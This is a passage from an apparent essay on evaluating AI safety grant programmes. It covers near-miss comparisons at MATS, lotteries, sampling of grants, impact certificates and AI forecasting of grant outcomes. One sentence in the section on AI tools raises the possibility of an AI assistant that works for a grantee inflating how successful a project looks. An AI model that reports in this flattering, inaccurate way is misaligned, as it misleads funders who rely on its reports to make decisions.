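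The panel consulted 15 current and former officials and used a standard form to rate agency events. It studied one complete programme, a portfolio of 63 energy storage projects and ten individual projects. Consultants analysed the agency's confidential records, including applications, reviewers' scores and progress reports, and gave the panel only combined results. They worked in the agency's offices where confidentiality was a concern.

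Another consultant compared 5,896 US Department of Energy awards, 263 of them from ARPA-E, by searching the acknowledgements of scientific papers for award numbers. An AI safety funder could make the same search possible at almost no cost by asking grantees to include a grant number in every paper.

The consultants also tested the judgement of ARPA-E's staff, who can choose projects that outside reviewers scored poorly. They compared the results of funded projects that would have won on scores alone with the results of those that would not. If the lower-scoring projects do just as well, staff are probably seeing something that the reviewers missed. Coefficient Giving could run this test on grants where its staff and outside advisers disagreed. The test would not show whether the rejected projects would have done better still.

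The panel was not fully independent, because the researchers in each case study reviewed and approved the account of their own project. This helps to prevent errors but may also have softened criticism. ARPA-E was only six years old, too young for its technologies to be in wide use, and the National Academies considered a full cost-benefit analysis infeasible with the data available. They advised the agency to track projects for at least ten years after funding ended, which is too long for a funder that expects AI to transform society within a few years.

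### Comparing people just above and just below the line

Even a panel with full access can't see what funded people would have done without the money. Applicants who narrowly missed selection give some indication. If they closely resemble the people who narrowly got in, a later difference between the two groups is probably due to the programme.

Suppose that 100 people narrowly win a place on a fellowship and 100 narrowly miss. Two years later, 60 of the fellows and 45 of the near misses work in AI safety. A count of alumni would credit the fellowship with 60 people, but the comparison credits it with 15. The standard error of the gap is

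√(0.60 × 0.40 / 100 + 0.45 × 0.55 / 100) ≈ 0.07,

so the 95% interval runs from about 1 to 29 percentage points. If each place cost $40,000, the best estimate of the cost per additional person would be about $270,000, but anything from $140,000 to about $3 million would be compatible with the data.

MATS has the records to attempt this. According to its *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 2,203 people applied for the summer 2026 fellowship and 804 reached the stage where mentors review applications. Mentors ranked 189, of whom 126 received offers and 63 went on a waiting list.

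The evaluator's choice of cutoff matters a great deal. AI models score the applications before mentors see them, and a cutoff based on those scores has hundreds of people on either side, but passing it rarely leads to a place. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* looks at the 14 lowest-scoring people who passed it in the usual way for empirical research, and mentors ranked none of them. People just above and just below the cutoff therefore had almost the same chance of becoming fellows, so comparing them would reveal almost nothing about the fellowship.

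The recorded scores also can't fully explain who passed the cut. MATS let 14 people through because of their coding test results, and another 133 based on AI recommendations for particular research streams. The rejected applicants had an average recorded score of 1.78, while the 14 lowest-scoring people who passed averaged 0.06.

MATS's *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* concludes that mentors almost never rank applicants from the bottom few tenths of the scores, but its table shows that they ranked 19% of the lowest tenth, 30% of the third-lowest and 2% of the fourth-lowest. An evaluator would need to resolve this discrepancy before using these records.

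Mentors' ranked lists are more promising. The last person to whom a mentor makes an offer and the next person on the list should be fairly similar, and getting an offer greatly raises the chance of a place. The main drawback is that the lists are short. With about 100 mentors and only 63 people on the waiting list, many mentors probably have no candidate who narrowly missed an offer, so an evaluator has to combine the lists.

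Economists have developed methods for this. *Breaking Ties*, by Abdulkadiroglu, Angrist, Narita and colleagues, studied New York City schools, which admit pupils through a mix of rankings and lotteries. It found that simple comparisons exaggerated the benefits of top-rated schools, especially those that select pupils by ability. An evaluator who combines lists must also allow for people's other options, since someone who narrowly misses a place with one mentor may get one with another.

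If the rates in the invented example held for MATS's 126 offers and 63 people on the waiting list, the interval would widen to about 0 to 30 points. Four cohorts of that size would narrow it to roughly 8 to 22 points. But many people with offers were well above the admission cutoff, and leaving them out would widen the interval again.

Some near misses will become fellows later. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 569 of the summer 2026 applicants, about 26%, had applied before. If all the fellows in the example attended, and 20% of the near misses got in on a later attempt, an evaluator could adjust for this:

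effect of attending = gap in results / gap in attendance = 15 / (1 − 0.2) ≈ 19 points

This assumes that attending later has the same effect and that rejection itself has no effect. Applicants who were narrowly rejected and attended a rival fellowship cause a similar problem, because comparing participants with them measures only the difference between the two fellowships' effects.

Competition for jobs can make the programme look better than it is. For example, 53 fellows and 52 near misses might have found jobs in AI safety without the fellowship. If having the fellowship on their CVs helps seven fellows get jobs that would otherwise have gone to near misses, the totals become 60 and 45. The gap grows from 1 to 15, but the number of people working in the field stays the same.

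The result also applies only to people near the line, so it might be a poor guide to what the fellowship does for its strongest participants. But it is what a donor needs to know when deciding whether to pay for more places.

### Drawing lots near the funding line

A funder can make the comparison more reliable by accepting the clearly strong applicants, rejecting the clearly weak ones and drawing lots among the rest. Any difference in ability between the lottery's winners and losers is then due to chance rather than the reviewers' preferences.

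Many funders would dislike choosing between borderline applicants by lottery, but they would lose little if they can't tell which of those applicants are better. At MATS, information from applications explained at most about 25% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows. Mentors may learn more from interviews and work tests, though, and a mentor with a clear favourite would have good reason to object to a lottery.

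Research grants are harder to evaluate because there are fewer of them. UK AISI received more than 800 applications for the first round of its Alignment Project, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. Comparing the funded projects with the 41 shortlisted proposals that missed out would give an imprecise estimate. If 60% of the funded projects and 45% of the others succeeded, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −5 to 35 percentage points. UK AISI's staff also helped shortlisted applicants improve their plans, and the comparison would miss any benefit from that help because both groups received it.

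Applicants who narrowly missed a grant can be informative even when there are too few of them for a precise estimate. A commenter on Alexander's blog suggested asking rejected applicants whether they had made progress without a grant. If most had gone ahead with other funding, the funded projects probably didn't all depend on the programme. Alexander turned down some good ideas in 2025 because of conflicts of interest, a shortage of money or a lack of time to evaluate them properly. Those applicants may be a better comparison group than people he rejected for weak proposals.

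### When four grants hold most of the value

All these methods work best when many grants have moderate effects. Suppose instead that four of a programme's 200 grants hold most of its value. An evaluator who examines 20 grants at random has about a 65% chance of missing all four:

(180 × 179 × 178 × 177) / (200 × 199 × 198 × 197) ≈ 0.65

The evaluator would have to examine 87 grants to have a 90% chance of including at least one of the four, and 195, nearly the whole programme, to have the same chance of including all four.

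A sample that does include a large success can be just as misleading. If the four best grants are worth 50 units each and the others 0.1 each, the programme is worth about 220 units. No random sample of 20 grants can give an estimate close to that total. A sample with none of the four would give an estimate of 20 units, and a sample with one would give about 520.

The remedy depends on what the evaluator wants to know:

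| Review of 200 grants | Large successes found, on average | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 20 at random, in depth | 0.4 of 4 | Usually misses every large success |
| The 20 largest, in depth | Depends on the programme | Misses small grants that did very well |
| All briefly, the 20 likeliest successes in depth | 3.2 of 4, if a brief look spots 80% | Shows little about the other grants |
| All briefly, 15 likely successes and 5 others in depth | About 3.2 of 4, on the same assumption | Five is too few for a precise check |

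Reviewing only the largest grants covers a lot of the money with little work, but would be a poor choice for a programme of small early grants like Manifund's. It is better to look briefly at every grant and then closely at the likely successes. The evaluator should also examine any grant that may have done serious harm, and a random sample of the rest to find out how often the brief look misses something.

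Someone still has to pick the likely successes, and if the funder's staff do it, they may choose the grants that reflect best on them. Manifund used an AI ranking of its past grants to choose the successes in its appeal to donors, *Regranting in 2026*. It doesn't seem to have published a closer check of the grants ranked low, where any missed successes or harmful projects would be.

### Paying for results afterwards

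Some people would rather pay for results after they happen. With an impact certificate, a project raises money at the start by selling an investor a claim to its future results. If the project goes well, a donor buys the certificate at a price that reflects what the project achieved. According to Alexander, Manifund runs a platform for these certificates.

Suppose an investor thinks a project has a 10% chance of achieving something a donor would pay $500,000 for. The certificate is then worth up to $50,000 at the start, before subtracting any compensation for the investor's risk. The donor pays only for success, and investors who predict well make money they can put into other projects.

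The donor still has to decide what the results were worth and how much would have happened anyway. Certificates therefore move the risk to investors without making the evaluation easier. They also work only if investors believe a donor will be there to pay several years later, and the sudden end of the FTX Future Fund shows how uncertain that can be.

Certificates can also reward dangerous projects, because their price can't fall below zero. If a project has an even chance of doing $500,000 of good or $600,000 of harm, its expected value is −$50,000. An investor who can sell the certificate after a success, and throw it away after a disaster, would still pay up to $250,000 for it. Donors could refuse to buy certificates from projects that were reckless at the start, but they would have to judge this after learning that the project had succeeded.

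Paying for past work directly is simpler. Alex Lintz, for example, has used Manifund to request mostly retroactive funding for work on AI safety communications strategy. A donor can examine such work before paying for it. But this suits people who could afford to do the work unpaid, and it encourages new work only if others expect to be paid afterwards too.

### AI systems that gather and score results

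AI could greatly reduce the work of following up every grant. When a team developing a gel to heal the brain after strokes hadn't sent an update, Alexander used OpenAI's o3 model to summarise its progress. *We're building grantmaking.ai*, a 2026 proposal for a public database of AI safety projects, describes AI assistants that would continuously update each project's profile with its progress and needs. The developers also plan to make applications, reviews and funding decisions public, so that reviewers build up a record that others can check.

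Such a database would help evaluators keep track of grantees years later. But an assistant that works for the grantee could make a project look more successful than it is, just as a person could, and a second AI system that scores the profile may rate it too highly because it is well written. Asked about downsides, one of the developers mentioned low-quality reviews, harm from public criticism and attempts to game the platform, and thought all of these manageable.

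FutureSearch uses AI to estimate counterfactual impact in advance. In August 2026 it published forecasts of what 18 AI safety proposals would achieve with no donation, a partial donation and the full amount requested. It gave the campaign group ControlAI a 39% chance of getting 250 parliamentarians to sign its statements without the donation and a 70% chance with the full $1 million. For Timaeus, the forecast chance that at least two outside groups would use or extend its methods rose only from 46% to 49%.

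By the end of 2028, evaluators will be able to check whether these things happened. But each project will have received only one amount of money, so nobody will see what ControlAI would have done with the other amounts. Evaluators could still test whether the forecasts were well calibrated across many projects, although that wouldn't prove that the estimated differences were right.

The forecasts count only public evidence, which may be too strict. FutureSearch noted that many leading labs and government institutes already privately use tools from the research group Transluce but rarely name such tools in official documents. A reviewer who relied on the public record could therefore mark a widely used tool as a failure.

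Grantees can also tailor their work to any published measure. In 2025 the head of an AI policy group that several funders had turned down argued that funders should use written scoring criteria, as programmes for homeless people do. One of those programmes gave up to eight points for providing the promised number of apartments and up to three for enrolling clients in health insurance. A grantmaker objected that a policy group judged by its meetings with congressional staff could arrange hundreds of pointless ones. The head replied that a funder could also score the quality of the meetings, and that it is often hard to appear to meet a detailed standard without really meeting it.

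Written criteria work well for apartments, which an inspector can count. They work less well for research, where the reviewer may need to be an expert to tell a useful result from one that is only impressive. Funders could use written criteria for what is easy to check and ask experts independent of both the funder and the grantee to judge the rest.

### Reviews that arrive in time

A review can improve only the grants that a funder has yet to make. Suppose a programme will spend $100 million a year for three more years, and a review would make later grants 5% more valuable. If the review is ready after one year, it improves $200 million of grants, for a gain of $10 million. If it takes two years, the gain is $5 million, and if it takes three, there is none. A two-year review would have to make later grants more than 10% more valuable to produce a larger gain than the one-year review.

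Early reviews have fewer results to examine, so there is a good case for doing a quick one after a year and returning to the most important grants later. ARPA-E's reviewers warned that pressure to show short-term successes could damage an agency with long-term aims. A funder can reduce that danger by using the first review to find projects that never started, need help or have changed direction, and judging the research itself later.

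Some of the work has to start before the programme ends. The National Academies urged ARPA-E to set up its tracking system as soon as possible, because a later start would make the system harder to build and less useful. For an AI safety programme, the equivalent is to record which applicants were narrowly rejected, what each applicant expected to achieve and how to reach them in two years.
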